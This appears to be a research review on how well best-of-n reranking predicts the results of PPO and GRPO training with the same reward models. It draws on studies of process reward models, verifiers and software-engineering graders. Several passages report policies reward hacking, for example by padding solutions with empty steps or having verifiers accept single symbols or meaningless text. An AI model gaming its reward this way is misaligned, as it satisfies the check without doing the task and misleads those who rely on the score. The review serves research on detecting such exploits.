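The Pearson correlations between accuracy and outcome in this experiment were 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO. Given those values, the correlation between best-of-n and PPO outcomes could be anything from −0.03 to 0.99. Wen and colleagues published both outcomes for all 90 pairs as two colored grids, but they didn't correlate the two. They note that PPO produced more extreme values.

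The paper comes closest to a direct test in a comparison of different ways to score a reward model. One of them is a small best-of-n test with five responses per prompt:

$$\frac{r_{\text{gold}}(\text{proxy's pick}) - \text{mean}(r_{\text{gold}})}{\max(r_{\text{gold}}) - \text{mean}(r_{\text{gold}})}$$

A proxy that always picks the best response scores 1, and one that picks at random scores 0 on average. In the earlier pool of four responses, with gold rewards of 1, 2, 4 and 3, the proxy picked the response with a reward of 3, so its score would be $(3-2.5)/(4-2.5)$, or 0.33.

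This best-of-5 score had a Spearman correlation of 0.67 with both the PPO outcome and the best-of-1,280 outcome, so a small best-of-n test predicted PPO as well as it predicted a much larger best-of-n test. But the best-of-5 score was hardly better than simpler measures. Accuracy on all pairs from the same five responses also had a correlation of 0.67, and accuracy on a single pair per prompt had a correlation of 0.64. The best measure, a rank correlation called $\xi$, reached 0.69.

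The best-of-5 figure of 0.67 is somewhat higher than the 0.54 that Malik and colleagues found for their twelve matching reward models. Wen and colleagues' experiment was an easier test in two ways. All ten reward models started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which was also the initial policy, so mismatched lineage couldn't affect the ranking. The reward models also differed mainly in how much label noise their training data had, and a reward model trained on many wrong labels will probably do badly under any method. When Wen and colleagues instead trained reward models on overlapping portions of the data, accuracy was a much worse predictor of the best-of-n outcome. They suspect that these reward models were too similar to tell apart, and the same may be true of Malik and colleagues' nine good ones.

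### The responses that matter for each method

Wen and colleagues also tested which response pairs are most informative. They sorted the responses to each prompt by gold reward, divided them into bands, and built many small test sets, each taking its preferred responses from one band and its rejected responses from a lower one. Then they checked how well accuracy on each test set predicted the outcomes of best-of-n and PPO.

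The most useful pairs for best-of-n contain a middling response and a poor one, while the most useful pairs for PPO contain a very good response and a middling one. Wen and colleagues attribute this difference to how strongly each method optimizes. PPO shifts the policy toward responses with a high gold reward, so the proxy's accuracy in ranking those responses matters more.

Suppose one reward model reliably rejects bad answers but can't tell a good answer from an excellent one, while another makes some mistakes with bad answers but ranks the good ones correctly. On this evidence, the first would tend to do better in ordinary best-of-n sampling and the second in PPO. A developer who already has gold scores for the pool of responses could calculate accuracy among only the best ones and give that figure more weight when predicting PPO results.

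The source of the responses mattered less. When Wen and colleagues used responses only from the policy's own model, accuracy correlated at 0.65 with the PPO outcome, compared with 0.53 to 0.60 when the responses came from each of three other models. For the best-of-n outcome, the policy's own responses gave the lowest correlation of the four, at 0.64. Each figure had an uncertainty of around 0.04, and the researchers concluded that testing on the policy's own responses may be unnecessary.

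#### Prompts affect one another in training

A separate result supports the argument that reinforcement learning spreads habits from one kind of prompt to another. Wen and colleagues divided the prompts into chat, hard chat, code, mathematics and safety, and measured accuracy and outcomes in each category. These are some of the Spearman correlations for the mathematics outcome:

| Category in which accuracy was measured | Mathematics outcome, best-of-n | Mathematics outcome, PPO |
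|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| Code | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 0.28 | 0.31 |

Under best-of-n, a reward model's accuracy on mathematics was by far the best predictor of mathematics results. Under PPO, it was the worst of the three predictors, and accuracy on safety prompts was the best. This is probably because, under PPO, a reward model's errors on safety questions can change how the policy answers mathematics questions.

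Code was an exception, because accuracy on code was the best predictor of the code outcome under both methods, with correlations of 0.72 for best-of-n and 0.53 for PPO. Still, a best-of-n test limited to the task a developer cares about could give a clear result for that task and miss problems caused by other prompts in the training mix, so a safer test set would cover the whole mix.

Wen and colleagues also found that as they paraphrased a larger share of the test prompts, the correlation between accuracy and the PPO outcome kept falling, while the correlation between accuracy and the best-of-n outcome was less affected.

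#### Equal accuracy, different declines

If a reward model's only fault is random noise, accuracy determines how much of a gain in proxy reward is real. Call the real share $s$, which is the variance ratio given earlier for noise. When both the gold reward and the noise follow normal distributions, the proxy and gold differences between two random responses have a correlation of $\sqrt{s}$. Two normal variables with that correlation have the same sign with probability

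$$A = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{s}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \sin^2\!\big(\pi(A - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

where $A$ is the accuracy. (Wen and colleagues solve an equivalent integral numerically.) An accuracy of 65% means that about 21% of a proxy gain is real. At 75% it is half, and at 90% it is about 90%.

The best-of-n results didn't all fit this relationship. When the gold standard was the cleanest reward model, the gold reward hardly fell for any proxy as $n$ increased. When it was a reward model trained with 15% of its labels flipped, the gold reward fell noticeably for nearly all the proxies, including some about as accurate as those in the first case. Wen and colleagues conclude that faults other than random noise were involved and that accuracy alone can't reveal them.

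This is a good argument for running best-of-n instead of relying on an accuracy benchmark, because the best-of-n curve shows the decline directly. The curves cover only best-of-n, though, so they don't show whether PPO would decline for the same pairs.

### Other studies that ran both methods

Several other groups have used the same reward models for both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, usually to validate a new benchmark. They typically report how well the benchmark predicts the results of each method, which doesn't settle how the two methods' results are related, for the reason given above.

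In *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) trained proxy reward models on different amounts of data and ran both best-of-n and PPO against them. They tracked the score from a gold reward model and the share of problems solved correctly. Checking correctness can expose errors that the proxy and gold models share. Scores on their benchmark, RewardMATH, had a strong positive correlation with the results of optimized policies, while scores on the older RewardBench had only a weak one. They attribute RewardMATH's stronger correlation partly to comparing each correct solution with many wrong ones, and to choosing wrong solutions that resemble the correct one in everything except correctness.

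In later work on overoptimization, which introduced the measure $\gamma$, Kim and colleagues looked for benchmarks that predict a best-of-n curve. Even a benchmark that predicted the curve perfectly would forecast PPO results only as well as best-of-n does. Its value to someone planning a training run therefore depends on the correlation between best-of-n and PPO results, which most of these studies do not report.

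Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the closest GRPO counterpart to the experiment by Malik and colleagues, in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. They built a benchmark of cultural knowledge and values in ten languages. To validate it, they ran best-of-16 with 20 reward models and GRPO with 17, again starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT and with a KL penalty of 0.05. Scores on their benchmark correlated strongly and positively with the best-of-16 results. They also explained more than 60% of the variation in the GRPO results on each task, whereas scores on a translated general benchmark explained less than 10%.

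Their 17 reward models were trained from various starting models, but the benchmark still predicted the GRPO results well. This suggests that a mismatch of lineage may do less harm in some settings than it did in the PPO runs of Malik and colleagues. The tasks and the algorithm both differed, so it isn't clear which would be responsible. The result also doesn't imply that best-of-16 would have predicted GRPO. If a benchmark explained exactly 60% of the variation in each method's results, the correlation between the two could still be as low as 0.2.

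*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can tell which of two good responses meets a particular user's stated needs. The best reward model chose correctly no more than 76% of the time in any subject area. Ma and colleagues ran both best-of-n and PPO, and report that their benchmark correlated more strongly with the results of each than earlier benchmarks did. Like the other studies, theirs compared the benchmark with each method but did not compare the two methods with each other.

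Some recent papers use both methods but test too few reward models to establish a correlation. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports best-of-n results and also uses two reward models to train policies with GRPO. One of the reward models was trained on written criticism as well as verdicts, and its policy beat the other by an average of about 13 percentage points across four judges. Even if best-of-n ranked the two reward models the same way, that would be weak evidence of a correlation, because two rankings of two items agree by chance half the time.

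#### Reward models that are right for the wrong reasons

*R-Align* (2026) did not test best-of-n sampling, but it suggests another reason why a reward model that picks good responses may not train a good policy. It examines reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Across the models tested, the share of correct verdicts had a Pearson correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the performance of policies trained with them, depending on the benchmark. A stricter score that also counts the soundness of the reasoning had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96.

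On one benchmark, the reward models all gave correct verdicts between 73% and 76% of the time, a range too narrow to show much correlation. But the stricter score did separate them, so the differences were real. A reward model may prefer the right answer because it is longer or better formatted, and that preference stops distinguishing right answers from wrong ones once the policy learns to make every answer long and well formatted. Best-of-n would catch this shortcut only if the pool contained enough long, well-formatted wrong answers.

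#### One reward model, different outcomes

*You Only Judge Once* (2026), a study of reward models for images and text, shows how much the training result can depend on the training run, though all these comparisons treat it as a property of the reward model. The researchers used GRPO to train four policies on a reward model that scores one response at a time. The runs started from the same model and used the same data, but differed in learning rate, KL penalty and how much of the policy was trained.

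Two of the four runs ended in reward hacking, in which a policy gets a high score without doing the task. In one of them, the policy answered every input with a string of exclamation marks, and its accuracy on a standard set of questions about images fell to about zero. The researchers say this happened because absolute scores for single responses are unstable under GRPO.

A best-of-n test of that reward model would have given one curve for all four runs, so it couldn't have predicted which of them held up. This limits how high the correlation between best-of-n and training results can be in any study that trains only one policy per reward model, because training results also depend on the settings and on chance.

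## Reasoning tasks where reward models help reranking but fail in training

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the final answer. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) credit such checks with much of the recent progress in both fields, where GRPO is a common training algorithm. They also warn that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it depends less on independent evidence.

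Developers still use learned graders for these tasks because exact checks reject some correct answers, and marking a long solution only as right or wrong gives little information about where it failed.

### Outcome models, process models and verifiers

An *outcome reward model* gives a whole solution one score, which estimates the chance that the final answer is right. Developers train it on sampled solutions whose answers they have checked.

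A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution. Having people label the steps is expensive, so Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, labeled them automatically. A 7-billion-parameter model finished the solution eight times from each step, and the step counted as correct if any attempt reached the right answer. This standard is lenient, because if the model solves a problem half the time, a step that contributes nothing will still pass 99.6% of the time.

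A *model-based verifier* checks whether a response's answer matches a reference answer. It can recognize that 0.5π and 90° are the same angle, which a simple program might not. It needs the reference answer, so it can't rerank responses to unsolved problems, but a developer can still test it with best-of-n on problems with known answers.

### Step scores that add up

Researchers have to combine a process reward model's many scores into one before they can rerank solutions. They usually take the lowest, since a single wrong step can ruin a solution. Reinforcement learning normally adds the scores up. In this invented example, the two methods disagree:

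| Solution | Lowest score | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Three sound steps, scoring 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| The same three steps and ten empty ones, scoring 0.2 each | 0.2 | 4.6 |

Reranking solutions by their lowest step score returns the first solution, but training on the sum of the step scores reinforces the second, even though the process reward model gave the empty steps low scores.

Gao, Xu and colleagues saw this happen in 2024 when they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO. A correct answer earned 5 points and each step up to 1, so six extra steps scoring 0.9 were worth more than a correct answer. The policy learned to write many short steps that did nothing to solve the problem. These are the results on MATH, a set of competition problems:

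| Reward used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 24.90% |
| Exact check | 30.58% |
| Exact check and outcome reward model | 30.57% |
| Exact check and summed step scores | 11.16% after one epoch |
| Exact check and normalized step scores | 29.66% after two epochs, 12.36% after five |
| Exact check and step scores with Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

*Clip* and *Delta* are two ways to limit the sum. Clip subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero, so an extra step can't raise the total. With a threshold of 0.8, the two solutions in the example get totals of 0 and −6. Delta subtracts the next step's score from each step's score and drops the last step's score. The later scores cancel, so the total equals the first step's score, however many steps follow. Both solutions get 0.9. In tests on artificial examples, two simpler remedies,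 a fixed penalty per step and dividing by the number of steps, could still favor some repetitive solutions over correct ones.

Reranking by the lowest score couldn't have revealed this exploit at any $n$, because an extra step never raises the minimum. Reranking by the sum might have revealed it, because the selected solutions would have more steps as $n$ grows. Accuracy wouldn't necessarily fall, since the initial policy's long solutions may be right as often as its short ones.

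Gao, Xu and colleagues describe reward models of these kinds as strong rerankers but give no best-of-n results for their own. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) provide a more direct comparison in *Stop Summation* because they used the same process reward model for reranking and training. They built it on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and trained it on human-labeled steps. In a best-of-1,024 test with responses from DeepSeek-7B, it raised accuracy on MATH from 42.4% to 62.6%, compared with 57.4% from choosing the most common answer.

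When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the sum of the step scores, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was around 30%, down from 39.5% for the initial policy. Adding an exact check on a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the collapse. The policy had learned to write the preliminary thinking, which scored well, without solving the problem.

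They then changed the training reward to match the one used in reranking. Each step's score $r_i$ becomes

$$r_i^* = \frac{\exp(-r_i/T)}{\sum_{j}\exp(-r_j/T)}\; r_i$$

With a small $T$, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score, so the sum of the new scores is close to that score. At the paper's setting of $T=0.1$, the two solutions in the example get 0.84 and 0.20.

With this change, the same process reward model trained a good policy without any checked answers. The policy's average accuracy at its best checkpoint was 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for training on exact checks alone. Best-of-1,024 was therefore a good guide to how the process reward model would perform in training, but only when training combined its scores in the same way.

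Using both rewards, with exact checks on a tenth of the problems, gave 53.3%. Nine-tenths of the lead over exact checks alone comes from AMC23, a benchmark with only 40 problems, which makes the result less impressive. On the two other initial policies, the leads were 3.8 and 2.7 points.

Cheng and colleagues also describe an exploit caused by the training algorithm. In one version, the baseline for computing advantages penalized solutions with more steps, and the policy learned to put everything into one very long step. Best-of-n has no such baseline, so it couldn't have shown this problem.

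Process rewards have also caused trouble in newer work. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) used GRPO to train video-editing agents with both a process reward and an outcome reward. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. Late in training, the agents still gathered evidence with their tools but often stopped before committing to a final result. Reducing the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 eased the problem. The problem would have been hard to predict from a best-of-n test on the initial policy, because the process reward was useful early in training and became harmful only later.

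### Graders that repeat an exact check

In experiments by Gao, Xu and colleagues, the outcome reward model neither helped nor hurt training. They suggest that it added nothing because the exact check already showed which answers were right. The outcome reward model could still have done well on its own in a best-of-n test, because that would measure how well it picks answers without the exact check.

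Best-of-n sampling predicts the training result better if it ranks samples by the whole training reward. A correct answer earned 5 points and the outcome reward model's estimate could add at most 1, so reranking by the total returns a correct answer whenever the pool contains one. With 16 samples from the initial policy, this would solve 55.68% of the MATH problems, the same as reranking by the correctness check alone. The test would therefore have predicted no gain in accuracy from adding the reward model, which is what happened in training.

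Best-of-n sampling can't show whether extra scores make learning faster. Cheng and colleagues found that training with step scores took about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on a set of MATH problems as training with exact checks alone. Gao, Xu and colleagues found that adding step scores with Clip and Delta changed final accuracy on MATH by between −0.42 and +0.86 points across six initial policies, compared with the exact check alone. Differences of that size could be due to chance.

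GRPO may also need a process reward model less than it seems to. Sullivan and Koller prove that when several responses in a group share an opening, GRPO in effect rewards that opening with the average of their outcomes. If three responses share an opening and two of them are right, the opening gets a reward of 2/3. The proof assumes one update per batch and a common variant of the GRPO loss. In their training runs on mathematics, responses often shared openings, so the exact check already provided some credit for individual steps.

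Cheng and colleagues also report that few developers train with learned process reward models, because step labels are costly and the models are easy to exploit. They note that in 2025 the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a prominent reasoning model trained with GRPO, listed process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts.

A learned grader is more useful when the exact check rejects some correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested programs that compare mathematical answers by fixed rules. The answers these programs accepted were right more than 99% of the time, but the programs also rejected 14% of correct answers on average. They rejected correct answers more often when the answers came from stronger models.

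Huang, Zeng and colleagues therefore sent every rejected answer to a second judge, an off-the-shelf reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO using this setup, its average accuracy on six benchmarks reached 57.3%, compared with 55.0% using the rules alone. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong model-based verifier matters most when answers are hard to check. On a dataset with many plain numerical answers, the choice between rules and a verifier made less difference.

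### Exploits that the initial policy rarely writes

Huang, Zeng and colleagues next fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter judge to verify answers. Among answers that the rules had rejected, the judge now recognized 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of those it accepted were correct, up from 68%. These tests measure classification rather than best-of-n performance, but like best-of-n, they use ordinary responses from a fixed model.

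Training with the better classifier produced a worse policy. After about 450 iterations, the training reward jumped while the reward from GPT-4o, the gold standard, fell steeply. The policy had learned to exploit the verifier, which accepted some answers consisting of a single symbol or meaningless text. Accuracy at the best checkpoint was 55.6%, barely higher than with the rules alone, and training later collapsed.

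A best-of-n test would probably have missed this. If the initial policy almost never produced such a response, a pool of 1,000 would rarely contain one, as with the one-in-a-million exploit described earlier. Even if the pool did contain one, the exploit would only tie with the correct answers on a problem the policy can solve, because the verifier outputs only yes or no.

Accuracy might not fall even with a much larger pool. The exploit is most likely to be selected on problems where the pool has no correct answer, and selecting it there doesn't lower accuracy because every other response is also wrong. The proxy reward would rise while the gold reward stayed the same, so a developer would have to look at the gap between them to detect the exploit.

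Such a response has a much larger effect in GRPO. If a verifier accepts only one response in a group of $G$, that response's advantage is $\sqrt{G-1}$, or 2.6 for a group of eight. On problems the policy can't solve, training reinforces only accepted exploits, which the policy can then use on other problems.

To search for such weaknesses, Huang, Zeng and colleagues wrote 13 types of misleading answer and tested many verifiers on them. Their fine-tuned judge accepted some types more often than the original judge did, including answers with a misleading opening (35.0%, up from 21.7%). But it accepted meaningless text less often (10.6%, down from 20.8%), although this was one of the two exploits that the policy went on to use. The original judge also accepted many of the misleading answers, yet the policy trained with it performed well and showed no visible exploitation. The researchers suspect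 that their policy was too weak to find the original judge's faults.

The type of verifier mattered more than its accuracy on ordinary answers. Both versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter judge write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, whereas xVerify-3B-Ia, a 3-billion-parameter verifier, gives its verdict directly. xVerify-3B-Ia accepted at most about 1% of each main type of misleading answer and beat both versions of the judge at ordinary classification. These good results carried over to training. When Huang, Zeng and colleagues trained a policy with it, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of the gold reward throughout.

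The process reward model of Cheng and colleagues eventually failed in a similar way. When they trained without checked answers, the policy began around step 270 to write short irrelevant remarks or nothing at all. The reward model's score for each step doesn't depend on later steps, so these responses got high scores even though no solution followed. They also had only one step, which left fewer chances for a low step score to bring down the minimum. Reranking would have selected such a response if the pool had contained one, so best-of-1,024 probably missed the problem because the initial policy almost never wrote them.

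In another run, with the process rewards doubled, the policy learned to write long, repetitive solutions that the exact check accepted as correct. Training collapsed within five updates. Reranking with the same check as the gold reward couldn't have exposed this fault at any $n$, because the check would have counted those solutions as successes.

### Two graders with the same best-of-32 result

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) has the most direct comparison in programming. Its reward models are for agents that fix problems in real software, where the available tests are often unreliable. Given the full record of an agent's attempt, the models estimate the chance that it succeeded.

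Two early versions of the reward model, A and B, did almost equally well at reranking 32 attempts at each of 500 tasks. A raised the share of solved tasks by 4.7% and B by 4.5%. In reinforcement learning, A led to steady improvement, but training with B became unstable and eventually collapsed.

Other measurements did separate the two. The AUC, the probability that a successful attempt scores higher than a failed one, was 0.095 higher for A, and A's scores matched the actual success rates about three times as closely. These differences can disappear in best-of-n because it tests only the top pick. Suppose half of 32 attempts succeed, and a reward model gives one of the successes a very high score and scores the rest at random. Best-of-32 then always picks a success, but the AUC is only 0.53, and training would get almost no useful information from the other 31 attempts.

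Neither rarity nor summed step scores explain this failure. A larger $n$ might not have helped, but the existing attempts were enough to calculate both extra measurements. Two reward models are too few, though, to establish which measurement matters. Shum and colleagues also calculate the AUC over attempts at all 500 tasks together. That figure rises when a reward model distinguishes easy tasks from hard ones, so an AUC calculated separately for each task would be more relevant.

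Best-of-n did identify some poor reward models. When the reward model was trained on fewer than about 5,000 attempts, results could get worse as $n$ increased, but with more than 20,000 they generally improved. Adding training attempts beyond 25,000 improved reranking little, though the scores continued to separate successes from failures more clearly.

The final version, SWE-RM, did well at both reranking and training. With best-of-32, it raised the share of tasks solved by Qwen3-Coder-Flash from 51.6% to 62.0%, the best result of the five graders compared. Shum and colleagues then trained a 30-billion-parameter policy with GSPO, a close relative of GRPO. The policy solved 54.8% of tasks when trained with both the tests and SWE-RM, compared with 51.8% when trained with the tests alone.

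They also trained a policy on a reward model that had similar reranking results but a lower AUC and less reliable scores. On four other sets of tasks, that policy did much worse:

| Task set | Tests only | SWE-RM only | Tests and SWE-RM | Less reliable reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Live (Lite) | 20.0 | 20.4 | 22.4 | 12.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 33.3 | 33.0 | 35.7 | 21.0 |
| Multi-SWE-bench Mini | 18.5 | 18.8 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
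| Terminal Bench | 30.0 | 31.3 | 32.5 | 15.0 |

SWE-RM shows that the best reranker can also train a good policy, but Shum and colleagues considered AUC and the reliability of its scores, as well as best-of-n, when they selected its training data. A high AUC isn't a substitute for good best-of-n results. The SWE-Gym verifier, an older grader, had almost the same AUC as SWE-RM on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash (0.776 against 0.783), but its best-of-32 picks solved only 51.2% of tasks, slightly fewer than a single attempt solved.
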